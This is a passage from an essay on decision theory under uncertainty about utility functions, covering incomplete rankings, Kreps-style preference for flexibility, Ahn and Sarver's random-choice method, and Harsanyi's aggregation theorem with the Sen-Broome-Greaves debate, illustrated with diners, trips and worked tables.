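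If each theory is complete and the Pareto condition holds, the utility functions in the set can differ only in their constants and multipliers. Suppose the donor initially has equal credence in the two theories and thinks a unit on the beauty theory is worth between half a unit and two units on the welfare theory. The hospital is worth 30 on the welfare theory, and we vary the landscape's value on the beauty theory and her credence in that theory.

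| Landscape's value | Credence in the beauty theory | Landscape's score | Hospital's score | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.5 | 7.75 to 31 | 15 | neither |
| 32 | 0.5 | 8 to 32 | 15 | neither |
| 70 | 0.5 | 17.5 to 70 | 15 | landscape |
| 31 | 0.7 | 10.85 to 43.4 | 9 | landscape |

A rough comparison of units is therefore enough for many decisions, and credences still matter. If the set allows every positive multiplier, the comparison settles only cases where the theories don't conflict, as the sceptic claims.

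Such a theory needs a new formulation of continuity. In the hospital and meadow example, the sceptic can agree that sparing the meadow is best and clearing it for nothing is worst, because that is true on both theories. But any gamble between those two outcomes is worse than building on the meadow according to the welfare theory and better according to the beauty theory, so no gamble is exactly as good as building there. Nau instead requires that if the first option is at least as good as the second in every pair of a converging sequence, the same is true of the limiting pair. The sceptic's ranking satisfies this requirement.

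Without completeness, it is also harder to derive credences from the ranking. Nau found that the usual axioms for making utility independent of the state then guarantee only that at least one function in the set separates into a probability and a utility. A set made up only of such functions requires a stronger axiom. The theorem by Seidenfeld and colleagues gives utilities that are only almost independent of the state. Here utility is supposed to vary with the theory, so the product rule applies again, and the agent has to get her credences from elsewhere.

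Without completeness, the ranking may also allow the donor to make a series of choices that leaves her with a worse option than she started with. Suppose she is about to protect the landscape worth 32. She may switch to the hospital, since neither option is better, and then to the landscape worth 31, for the same reason. The second landscape is worse than the first on the beauty theory and no better on the welfare theory. She can avoid this by remembering what she has given up and refusing to settle for anything worse, but the incomplete ranking of pairs doesn't by itself require her to do so.

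## Choosing between menus while unsure of one's future tastes

Riedener's theorem needs comparisons between prospects that nobody can choose between, but people reveal one kind of utility uncertainty through ordinary choices. A diner who doesn't know what she will feel like eating next Friday may book a restaurant with a longer menu, even if it costs more. Economists have worked out how much one can infer from such bookings about her possible utility functions, her credences in them and their relative units.

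### Kreps and the preference for flexibility

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (David Kreps, 1979) studies an agent who picks a menu now and one item from it later, when she knows her taste. Suppose one restaurant serves only fish, another only steak, and a third both. A diner will be in the mood for either fish or steak, and thinks the two equally likely.

| Menu | Best dish in a fish mood | Best dish in a steak mood | Average |
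|---|---|---|---|
| {fish} | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| {steak} | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| {fish, steak} | 10 | 6 | 8 |

A diner prefers a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only fish and to one that serves only steak. If she knew that she would want fish, {fish, steak} would be exactly as good to her as {fish}, and the same holds for steak. Her strict preference for the longer menu over both shorter ones is therefore a sign that she is uncertain about her future taste.

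Kreps assumed three things about preferences between menus:

- They are complete and transitive.
- A menu is at least as good as any menu it contains.
- If adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference once the menu has other items too. A diner who doesn't care whether {fish, steak} also includes soup doesn't care whether {fish, steak, pasta} does.

From these axioms he showed that some collection of future utility functions Uₛ, one for each possible taste s, represents the agent's preferences. The value of a menu x is

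V(x) = Σ max Uₛ(b)

where the sum runs over the tastes, and the maximum in each term runs over the items b in the menu. The formula contains no probabilities, but we can insert them by writing each Uₛ as a probability times another utility function, as in the table. When a menu has only one item, the formula then gives that item's combined value.

The theorem falls well short of deriving the combined value from the three mild axioms. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini 2001) shows that the sum is optional in Kreps's framework. In one of its examples, an agent with three possible tastes multiplies the best utilities available under the first two and adds the best available under the third. A plain sum with different utilities gives the same ranking of menus, so her choices can't show which rule she follows.

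The tastes aren't determined either. Suppose a diner can have fish, steak or pasta, and simply prefers more dishes to fewer. Dekel and colleagues give two lists of tastes that explain this equally well. On the first list, each dish is the favourite in one of three moods, with a utility of 2, and the other two dishes tie at 1. On the second, the diner never has ties:

| | Mood 1 | Mood 2 | Mood 3 |
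|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 with the first list, and 3, 5 and 6 with the second. The ranking is the same, although no preference appears on both lists.

### Menus of lotteries

Dekel and colleagues solved this problem by allowing menus to contain lotteries. Suppose the diner can have either fish or a coin toss between steak and pasta, and the restaurant offers to add a coin toss between fish and steak. With the first list of tastes, the menu is worth 5 with or without the addition, because in every mood one of the original options is at least as good. With the second list, the addition raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, because in mood 2 it has an expected utility of 1.5 and each of the original options has 1. So a diner who wants the addition can't have the first list of tastes.

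They also assume an independence axiom for menus. Mixing two menus half and half gives a menu of coin tosses, one for each pairing of an item from the first menu with an item from the second. For example, mixing {fish, steak} with {pasta} gives a menu with two items, a coin toss between fish and pasta and another between steak and pasta. The axiom requires that if one menu is better than another, it remains better when we mix both with the same third menu in the same proportions.

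Their defence of the axiom has two steps:

1. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the diner gets {fish, steak} or {pasta}. The ordinary independence axiom applies to such tosses, with menus as the prizes.
2. The coin toss between the menus should be as good as the mixed menu. If the diner's later taste obeys the vNM axioms, she will choose the toss between fish and pasta exactly when she prefers fish to steak. In either mood, then, she has a half chance of her preferred dish and a half chance of pasta, whether the coin lands before or after she orders.

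The second step assumes that she doesn't care when she learns how the coin landed, and that she is confident she will satisfy independence later. An agent who expects to choose the way many people do in Allais's paradox therefore has no reason to accept this step.

If preferences over menus satisfy independence, completeness, transitivity and continuity, and at least one preference is strict, the value of a menu is a weighted sum over future tastes, each of which satisfies the vNM axioms. Every representation with tastes of this kind must be additive or a rescaling of an additive one. If adding options never makes a menu worse, all the weights are positive. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) found in a corrigendum that the original continuity axiom was too weak for this result and replaced it with a stronger one.

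The set of future tastes is also essentially unique, provided that we count only tastes that satisfy the vNM axioms. Suppose two different lists of tastes both fit the diner's choices, and one taste, t, is on only one of them. We set an upper limit on utility for every taste on either list, and form a menu of all the lotteries that stay within every limit. We then enlarge the menu by dropping the limit for t. With suitable limits, the larger menu offers something better if t turns out to be her taste, and nothing better otherwise. She would therefore value the enlargement if the list with t were correct, but not if the other list were, so the two lists can't both fit her choices.

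### The same choices with different probabilities

The theorem identifies the tastes the diner considers possible, but not how likely she thinks they are. Her value for a menu depends on products of probability and utility, as with bets on utility functions in Savage's framework. Suppose we lower the probability of a fish mood from 1/2 to 1/4 and raise that of a steak mood from 1/2 to 3/4. Every menu keeps the same value if we double the utilities in the fish mood and multiply those in the steak mood by 2/3.

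| Menu | Fish mood (1/4) | Steak mood (3/4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| {fish} | 20 | 2 | 6.5 |
| {steak} | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| {fish, steak} | 20 | 4 | 8 |

Two diners can value every menu equally, including menus of lotteries, even though they have different beliefs about their future tastes. The first thinks she is as likely to want fish as steak, and that missing the fish when she wants it is twice as bad as missing the steak when she wants it (a loss of 6 compared with 3). The second expects to want steak on three evenings out of four, but thinks that missing the fish when she wants it is six times as bad as missing the steak when she wants it (12 compared with 2). They would book the same restaurants and pay the same for a longer menu.

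Choices between menus reveal more than choices between single dishes. The values of the one-dish menus, 6.5 for fish and 5 for steak, don't show whether the diner considers more than one taste possible. The menu with both dishes is worth 8, so adding steak to the fish menu raises its value by 1.5, and adding fish to the steak menu raises its value by 3. These increases are the products for the two moods.

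### Adding the frequency of later choices

A waiter who sees what the diner orders has information that her bookings don't contain. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random expected utility*, studied such choices on their own. Their data are the frequencies with which an agent picks each lottery from each menu. They ask when we can explain these frequencies by supposing that she draws a vNM utility function at random and then picks the lottery that it ranks highest. This is possible if and only if the frequencies satisfy four conditions:

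- Monotonicity: adding lotteries to a menu never makes her more likely to choose one that was already there.
- Extremeness: she never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu.
- Linearity: mixing every lottery on the menu with the same further lottery leaves the frequencies unchanged, which is the independence axiom in another form.
- Mixture continuity: the frequencies change continuously as the proportions of a mixture change.

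Choice frequencies determine the probability of each taste, but not the units of the utility functions. If a diner orders fish on a quarter of evenings, the probability that she prefers fish on a given evening is one quarter, but we can't tell from her orders how strongly she prefers it.

Ahn and Sarver (2013) combined the two kinds of data in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*. An observer can infer the products from the diner's bookings and the probabilities from her orders, then divide to get the differences in utility. In the example, the products are 3 for the fish mood and 1.5 for the steak mood. If the diner orders fish from {fish, steak} half the time, the differences in utility are 6 and 3. If she orders it a quarter of the time, they are 12 and 2. With more than two tastes, several might share the same favourite dish, but Ahn and Sarver show how to construct a menu of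 lotteries on which each of finitely many tastes has its own favourite.

Two axioms connect the stages:

- If adding a lottery to a menu makes the menu better, the agent sometimes chooses that lottery from the enlarged menu.
- If the agent sometimes chooses an added lottery, and would still sometimes choose it after any sufficiently small change to it and to the rest of the menu, then adding it makes the menu better.

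The second axiom includes small changes to exclude ties. If the restaurant adds a second, identical plate of fish, the diner may sometimes pick it, but the menu is no better. If the second plate were very slightly worse, she would stop choosing it.

Suppose the bookings fit the representation of Dekel and colleagues and the orders fit Gul and Pesendorfer's, with finitely many tastes in each. Ahn and Sarver prove that the two axioms then hold if and only if one set of tastes, probabilities and utility functions explains both the bookings and the orders. The probabilities are unique. The utility functions are unique up to a positive multiplier shared by all tastes and a constant that can differ between tastes. The data therefore determine a common unit, so someone considering whether to remove fish from the menu can compare the loss in one mood with the gain or loss in another. The data don't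 show whether the diner is better off in a fish mood or a steak mood.

### Whether frequencies measure beliefs

The two axioms concern only which tastes the agent anticipates, not whether she judges correctly how likely each taste is. Suppose the diner believes that the moods are equally likely and would lose 6 by missing the fish and 3 by missing the steak, as in the first table. In fact, she is in a fish mood only a quarter of the time. Both axioms hold, because she values having each dish available and sometimes orders each. But the method assigns her a credence of 1/4 in a fish mood, which implies that missing the fish is six times as bad for her as missing the steak, when it is really twice as bad.

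Ahn and Sarver acknowledge this choice and compare it with the usual practice of picking the probabilities that make utility the same in every state. They prefer their own method because it uses frequencies that an observer can check. The comparison is fair, but both methods are conventions about what to hold fixed. Savage's method gives the wrong probabilities for an agent who values a prize differently in different states, and Ahn and Sarver's does so for one who forecasts her tastes badly. It is reasonable to assume accurate forecasts for someone who has eaten hundreds of dinners, but much less so for Katherine, who is deciding whether to have another child and for whom there are no frequencies to observe anyway.

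The diner might also overlook a mood completely. Perhaps she never pays extra for pasta on the menu, yet orders it on one evening in ten. This violates the second axiom but not the first. Ahn and Sarver show that if the first axiom holds, we can still describe her as having accurate relative credences in the tastes she foresees. An observer can also infer the probability of the overlooked taste from her orders, but not its unit, since no booking shows how much she would give up to satisfy it. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that she may also start to foresee the pasta mood once she has experienced it, which would change her preferences between menus while an observer was still recording them.

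A diner's orders may vary even if her tastes do not. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) models an agent who randomises on purpose because she prefers some mixture of the options to any one of them. Such a diner might order fish half the time because that mixture suits her best, and the frequency would not show how likely she is to be in the mood for fish. The model implies violations of Gul and Pesendorfer's monotonicity condition. For example, adding pasta to the menu might make her order fish more often. An observer with enough data can therefore test for this kind of randomisation.

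### Holding something else fixed

Dekel and colleagues suggest another way to find the probabilities. Suppose the diner's utility is the sum of a term for food, which depends on her mood, and a term for money, which doesn't. If she would pay up to $12 to swap steak for fish in a fish mood, and up to $6 to swap fish for steak in a steak mood, and each dollar is worth the same to her, then the first swap raises her utility twice as much as the second. Since the product for the fish mood is also twice as large as the one for the steak mood, she must think the moods equally likely. Dekel and colleagues left the axioms for this representation to later research, and according to Ahn and Sarver, Pablo Schenone took up the approach in 2010.

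cousin_it proposed the same method for comparing a human life with a chicken's. It is more convincing here because the diner has the same bills to pay whatever she feels like eating, which gives us a reason outside her food preferences to think that a dollar is worth the same to her in both moods.

A third approach uses observable events, such as the weather. Nehring (1999) studied acts that give the agent a different menu in each state of the world. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses such acts to infer the agent's beliefs about her tastes. In his representation, the state can affect how likely each taste is, but the utility function depends only on the taste.

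Suppose sunshine and rain are equally likely, and the diner's choices between weather-dependent menus give the following products for each kind of weather:

| | Fish mood | Steak mood |
|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Rain | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Let F be the difference in utility between the dishes in a fish mood, and S the difference in a steak mood. Dividing a product by the corresponding difference gives a credence, and her credences must add up to 1 in each kind of weather:

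4.8/F + 0.6/S = 1

1.2/F + 2.4/S = 1

The only solution is F = 6 and S = 3, so her credence in a fish mood is 0.8 in sunshine and 0.2 in rain. If the weather had no effect on her credences, the two equations would be the same and the method would fail. The method would also give the wrong answer if, when in a fish mood, she enjoyed fish more in sunshine than in rain. Sadowski assumes that this doesn't happen, and by the product rule, choices between menus can't fully test that assumption.

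*Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2012) extends the idea to an agent who chooses repeatedly. Ahn and Sarver explain that in this model one can infer the agent's beliefs about her tastes in each period from the value she places on what comes afterwards. In the simplest version, her tastes in different periods are independent, so today's tastes don't help predict tomorrow's. We can then measure how strongly she wants fish today by how much of tomorrow's prospects she would give up for it, as we did with money above.

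### Tastes that don't settle which utility function is right

These results treat a future taste as something the agent wants to satisfy. But someone on a diet may expect to crave cake and prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve it. Dekel and colleagues allow for this by dropping the assumption that larger menus are never worse. The craving then has a negative weight in the sum, which we can't interpret as a credence that the craving is the right utility function to act on. Ahn and Sarver exclude such cases. Even a positive weight shows only that she now wants to accommodate the taste, perhaps without thinking that it reflects what is good for her.

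For the longer menu to be worth more, the diner must also learn her taste before she orders. Suppose instead that the restaurant takes orders in advance, when she still thinks the two moods equally likely. She will order fish from {fish, steak} because it has the higher average, so the longer menu is worth 6.5, the same as {fish}. She no longer prefers flexibility, and her choices no longer give evidence of her uncertainty, because they match those of someone with a single utility function that assigns each dish its combined value.

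If she learns something before ordering but not everything, menu choices reveal averages of her possible tastes. Suppose she orders at noon, when a hint has raised her credence in a fish mood to 0.8 or lowered it to 0.2, with equal chances. On the original scale, the utilities that guide her order are as follows:

| | After a hint of fish | After a hint of steak |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 |
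| Steak | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6 |

The menu with both dishes is now worth 7.1. The theorem of Dekel and colleagues would identify the two columns as her future tastes, and Ahn and Sarver's method would correctly give each a probability of 1/2. But neither column is one of the utility functions she was unsure about, and both already depend on how the units of those functions compare.

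An agent who doesn't know whether a chicken's life is worth as much as a human's is at best like someone unsure of her future tastes. No later experience will tell her which hypothesis is right, though she may expect to hear arguments about it and might want to keep both options open until then. How often she then favors the chickens would show how often the arguments persuade her to do so, which depends on the scale she uses to compare the hypotheses as well as on her credences in them.

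## Several agents who agree on the probabilities

A diner who must order before she knows her mood has much the same problem as two friends who must share one dish, because in both cases several utility functions bear on a single choice. The economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that if a group and all its members obey the vNM axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. An uncertain agent can treat her candidate utility functions as the members of such a group and get a weighted sum without the comparisons of mixed prospects that Riedener's theorem requires.

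### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob are going on a trip together. Some of their options are lotteries, and they accept the same probabilities for each. We make three assumptions:

- Ann's preferences between lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, and so do Bob's.
- The pair's joint ranking of the same lotteries also satisfies them.
- Pareto indifference: if Ann and Bob are both indifferent between two lotteries, the joint ranking treats the two as equally good.

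Choose any vNM utility functions for Ann, for Bob and for the joint ranking. Harsanyi's theorem is that there are numbers a₁, a₂ and c such that, for every lottery L,

V(L) = a₁ · EU₁(L) + a₂ · EU₂(L) + c

where V is the joint expected utility, EU₁ is Ann's and EU₂ is Bob's. An example shows where the addition comes from.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 1 | 0 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 |
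| Dublin | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lisbon | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Suppose a lottery gives a 50% chance of Cardiff, a 30% chance of Amsterdam and a 20% chance of staying at home. Its expected utility is 0.5 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, the same as Dublin's, so both are indifferent between the lottery and Dublin. By Pareto indifference, the two are equally good in the joint ranking. So if we set the joint utility of staying at home to 0, the joint utility of Dublin is 0.5 times that of Cardiff plus 0.3 times that of Amsterdam.

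No such lottery matches Lisbon, because the chances would have to be 90% and 60%, which add up to more than 100%. But a coin toss between Lisbon and staying at home gives Ann 0.45 and Bob 0.3, which matches a lottery with a 45% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam. The coin toss and the lottery therefore have the same joint utility. Doubling both shows that the joint utility of Lisbon is 0.9 times that of Cardiff plus 0.6 times that of Amsterdam, so Ann's weight is the joint utility of Cardiff and Bob's is the joint utility of Amsterdam.

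The general proof has the same structure:

1. List every member's expected utility for each lottery. When we mix two lotteries, their lists mix in the same proportions, because expected utility is linear in probability.
2. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same list have the same joint utility. The joint utility therefore depends only on the list.
3. The joint ranking also satisfies the vNM axioms, so the joint utility of a mixture is the corresponding mixture of joint utilities.
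4. By steps 1 to 3, the function from lists to joint utility preserves mixtures. On a set that contains every mixture of its members, the only functions that do this are weighted sums plus a constant.

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give a similar proof for two people dividing fruit. They note that Harsanyi's proof relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. Later proofs drop this assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

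### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference allows a group's ranking to go against its members' preferences. For example, a joint ranking that puts negative weights on both Ann's and Bob's utilities satisfies the condition, even though it ranks an option higher when it makes them both worse off. Harsanyi used this condition in 1955 and suggested a stronger one in a footnote.

The usual variants have simple consequences if the members' preferences are sufficiently different. For each member, there must be two lotteries such that this member strictly prefers one and all the other members are indifferent between them. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) call this condition Independent Prospects in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*.

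| Condition on the group | What it requires | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If every member is indifferent, so is the group | positive, negative or zero |
| Pareto indifference and weak Pareto | Also, if every member strictly prefers one lottery, so does the group | none negative, at least one positive |
| Strong Pareto | Pareto indifference, and if no member finds a lottery worse and at least one finds it better, the group prefers it | all positive |

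Weak Pareto excludes a negative weight for Bob. With such a weight, the group would reject a change that Ann likes very slightly and Bob likes a great deal, even though both want it. It still allows a weight of zero, since a group that always follows Ann never overrides a preference she and Bob share. Strong Pareto excludes zero as well, because it requires the group to side with Bob whenever Ann is indifferent and he isn't.

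If Independent Prospects fails, the group's ranking doesn't determine the weights, or even their signs. Suppose Carol joins the trip and her utility is always Ann's plus Bob's. A group that gives each of the three a weight of 1 ranks lotteries by twice Ann's utility plus twice Bob's. Weights of 3 for Ann, 3 for Bob and −1 for Carol give the same numbers. Fleurbaey and Mongin's *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015) uses a similar example to show that a negative weight is compatible with strong Pareto. Independent Prospects could easily fail for an uncertain agent, because one of her candidate utility functions may be a compromise between two others.

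### Whether the weights are credences

Suppose Clara is booking a trip for her father, who has either Ann's tastes or Bob's. Both candidate utility functions satisfy the vNM axioms. If Clara's own ranking of trips also satisfies them, and she follows the two candidates wherever they agree, then by Harsanyi's theorem her overall utility function is a weighted sum of the candidates. The axioms alone don't connect her utility function with the candidates, so she also needs the premise that she follows them where they agree. Under strong Pareto the weights are positive, and we can scale them to add up to 1, so they look like probabilities.

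Suppose Clara's weights are 0.8 for Ann's tastes and 0.2 for Bob's, with the utilities in the table above. By the product rule, each weight may be any combination of a credence and a scale with the right product:

| Reading | Ann's tastes: credence × scale | Bob's tastes: credence × scale |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Second | 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Third | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

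On the first reading, Clara thinks there is a 20% chance that her father has Bob's tastes, and that if he does, Amsterdam would matter as much to him as Cardiff would with Ann's. On the second, she thinks the chance is 10%, but that Amsterdam would then matter more than twice as much to him as Cardiff would with Ann's. She books the same trips either way. The weights are credences only if the candidate utility functions already share a scale, which the theorem doesn't provide.

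According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi argued that a rational person must act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, and that a moral person must likewise act as if she compared different people's utilities. Clara must do both, and we can't separate her probabilities from her utility comparisons by observing her choices of trip.

For a group, we might settle the weights by treating its members as equals. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The principle presupposes that we can compare these levels between people, and it implies that the group adds everyone's utilities on the same scale. Ann and Bob may have equal claims to a good holiday, but Clara has no reason to treat her candidates as equals when, for example, she has a credence of 0.1 in one and 0.9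 in another.

### What happens when the credences change

Harsanyi's theorem also covers only one set of individual preferences at a time. D'Aspremont and Mongin credit Amartya Sen with the objection that the weights might depend on the utility functions being added. If they do, the group has a separate formula for each set of preferences instead of a general rule for adding utilities.

An uncertain agent has the same problem with her credences. Suppose Clara finds some old postcards, and her credence that her father has Ann's tastes falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Her ranking of trips before the discovery satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions, and so does her ranking afterwards. But no assumption connects the two rankings, and any of the following rules would satisfy the theorem at both times:

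| Rule for the weights | Ratio at credences 0.8 and 0.2 | Ratio at credences 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Credence squared | 16 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Equal weights at all credences | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Credence, with Ann's scale four times as large | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Until Clara finds the postcards and her credences change, we can't distinguish the second rule from the fourth, because squaring the credences gives the same result as weighting by credence on a scale that favours Ann's tastes. Weighting by credence requires the candidates to keep the same relative scale as Clara learns more. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require this, but Riedener's does, because it applies the vNM axioms to mixed prospects with different credences.

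D'Aspremont and Mongin solve the corresponding problem for groups by holding everyone's preferences fixed and letting the group's ranking depend on which vNM utility functions represent those preferences. They also require the ranking to depend only on the options' utility numbers, whatever the options are. The weights are then the same for every choice of utility functions.

In Harsanyi's version, doubling Bob's utility function halves his weight and leaves the joint ranking unchanged. In theirs, his weight stays the same, so doubling his utility function can change the joint ranking even though his preferences haven't changed. The utility numbers in their version must therefore reflect the relative strength of different people's preferences. Their paper shows that, for a group of this kind, independence is equivalent to a standard condition for comparing differences in utility between people.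 Clara could use their version too, but only after deciding how strong her father's preferences would be on each hypothesis.

### Whether the sum is a sum of value

Harsanyi believed his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the goodness of an outcome is the sum of people's well-being. Sen replied that it was "primarily a representation theorem". If well-being has its own measure, the axioms don't guarantee that this measure matches vNM utility in anything beyond the order of outcomes.

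Suppose that each person's vNM utility is the square root of well-being, and that the group gives Ann and Bob equal weights.

| | Ann's well-being | Bob's well-being | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Lopsided outcome | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The group satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions and prefers the shared outcome, although a utilitarian would prefer the lopsided one. The group gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism.

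John Weymark (1991) points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities only because we chose vNM utilities to represent their preferences, a choice he regards as arbitrary. For example, the squares of Ann's expected utilities rank lotteries in the same order as the expected utilities themselves, provided none are negative. If we used the squares to represent her preferences, the group's utility would no longer be a weighted sum of the numbers for its members.

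John Broome's reply begins with what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, the principle that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if it gives her at least as much expected well-being. This would make utility proportional to well-being, apart from a constant, and Harsanyi's sum would be a weighted sum of well-being. Broome admits that the hypothesis looks implausible at first. It implies that a coin toss between 9 units of well-being and none is better for Ann than 4 units for certain, and many people would sensibly refuse the toss.

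But Broome doubts that we have "a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative" in the way this objection requires. We know that Cardiff is better for Ann than Dublin, but we may not know by how much until we ask which gambles would be equally good for her. He compares this use of gambles to weighing. If a coin toss between a banana and a coconut is exactly as good for someone as an apple, it is as though the banana and the coconut together balanced two apples. On this view, Bernoulli's hypothesis defines amounts of well-being where we had no definite ones before.

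Hilary Greaves develops a similar reply in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). She imagines movers handling cubic packages. One asks whether a package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Greaves thinks that "well-being" was indeterminate in the same way before decision theory, and that Harsanyi made the term more precise without changing the subject. On her view, whether vNM utility "really" measures well-being is therefore a question about words.

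She needs to explain why the vNM scale is a reasonable choice. She points out that rival scales exist, at least in principle. If well-being is pleasure, we could count the steps between one level of pleasure and the next, or measure the brain activity that produces pleasure. But two high levels of pleasure might have many more steps between them than two low levels that seem just as far apart. The vNM scale comes from judgments about which risks are worth taking, so it is at least somewhat connected to how much a change matters.

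This seems right about holidays, for which we have no other measure of strength. I'm less sure about pain. Someone who can compare how much two injuries hurt, or how long they last, has some idea of amounts of pain before she considers any gamble. She may still ask whether it is reasonable to be cautious about large amounts. Greaves grants that Sen and Weymark would have a real question if "well-being" already referred to one particular measure. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepted that a defence of Harsanyi by Broome and Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still didn't think it gave Harsanyi the support he needed.

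Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by starting, as he does, with well-being measured independently of risk. Their observer ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. They assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. From this and some technical assumptions, they prove that each person's well-being must be a vNM utility function.

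The table shows why the square root fails. The observer must rank the lopsided outcome above the shared one, because its total is 9 and the shared outcome's is 8. Harsanyi's theorem also requires her to rank them by a weighted sum of square roots, which favours the lopsided outcome only if Ann's weight is more than twice Bob's. But an outcome with 9 for Bob and 0 for Ann also has a total of 9, so she must rank it above the shared outcome too. That requires Bob's weight to be more than twice Ann's, and no weights meet both conditions.

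A utilitarian who thinks that people may reasonably be cautious about their own well-being can escape this result by rejecting the Pareto condition for lotteries. Suppose a coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 9 each or nothing. The toss has a higher expected total than the shared outcome, 9 compared with 8, but both would rather have the shared outcome. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that someone who finds the vNM or Pareto conditions unappealing can reject their assumption. Greaves has a different objection to their approach. She thinks their independent measure of well-being has no definite meaning, so an axiom about it can't settle anything.

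How much this dispute matters for the combined value depends on what the candidate utility functions describe. If they describe only what Clara's father would choose, they are vNM utilities by definition, and Sen's objection doesn't arise. If they are theories of value with their own measure of how good outcomes are, then on Sen's view the weighted sum may not be an expectation of value; it may add up square roots of value, for example. On Broome's and Greaves's view, each theory's vNM utilities can serve as its amounts of value, so the sum is a weighted sum of value.

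Whichever view is right, Harsanyi's theorem connects an agent's caution about risk on each candidate to its caution about which candidate is right. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk emphasise the corresponding connection for groups, between attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality. If every candidate ranks lotteries by the expected square root of value, the overall ranking adds up expected square roots too, and it may prefer an option worth 4 on both candidates to one worth 9 on the first and 0 on the second. If every candidate ranks lotteries by expected value, the overall ranking must add up expected values, so the agent can't be neutral about risk on each candidate and still be cautious about which candidate is right.

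None of the replies to Sen gives Clara a way to compare her father's two possible tastes. Greaves accepts that the theorem yields only a weighted sum, and she deliberately sets aside comparisons between people. Broome's method of weighing doesn't provide the comparison either, because each of its lotteries involves only one person's tastes.

### Weaker axioms

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) generalises Harsanyi's theorem to groups and members whose preferences may violate continuity or completeness, and shows how much of the sum remains without those vNM axioms.

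Continuity prevents Clara from giving one candidate absolute priority. If she follows Ann's tastes and uses Bob's only to break ties, like the defenders of My Favourite Theory with a tie-break, she satisfies all the other assumptions, but no pair of weights represents her ranking. We can still describe her ranking as a kind of sum if we let utilities be pairs of numbers, the first from Ann's tastes and the second from Bob's, and compare the second numbers only when the first are equal. So we need continuity to give every candidate a finite weight, but not to get the additive structure.

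Without completeness, Clara can leave the weights partly open, like the donor who could say only roughly how beauty compares with welfare. The problem is harder when the members themselves have incomplete preferences, so that each has a set of utility functions instead of one. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon studied such groups in 2013 and 2015. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) argues that their rules overlook some natural forms of unanimity, and uses a different axiom to obtain rules that respect these forms. An agent who gives some credence to a theory of value with gaps in its ranking faces a similar problem, since she must decide how to use each theory's whole set of functions as well as how to weight the theories.

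Independence is the most disputed axiom, and Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem without it. He used Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent has preferences between propositions, such as "I go swimming with friends". Each proposition keeps the probability that the agent actually gives it, so she never has to consider a gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather, as she may have to under vNM and Savage.

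This theory replaces independence with a weaker averaging axiom. If A and B can't both be true, the agent must rank "A or B" between them, and if she is indifferent between A and B, she must also be indifferent between each of them and "A or B". Broome found that his proof needed very strong additional assumptions, and he gave counterexamples to show why.

The weaker axiom still excludes the cautious rule that averages the square roots of the candidates' scores. As we saw, that rule can rank A and B equally but a coin toss between them higher. If A and B are equally probable whichever candidate is right, "A or B" has the same expected scores as the toss, so the rule ranks it above both A and B, which violates averaging as well as independence.

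## Several agents who disagree about the probabilities

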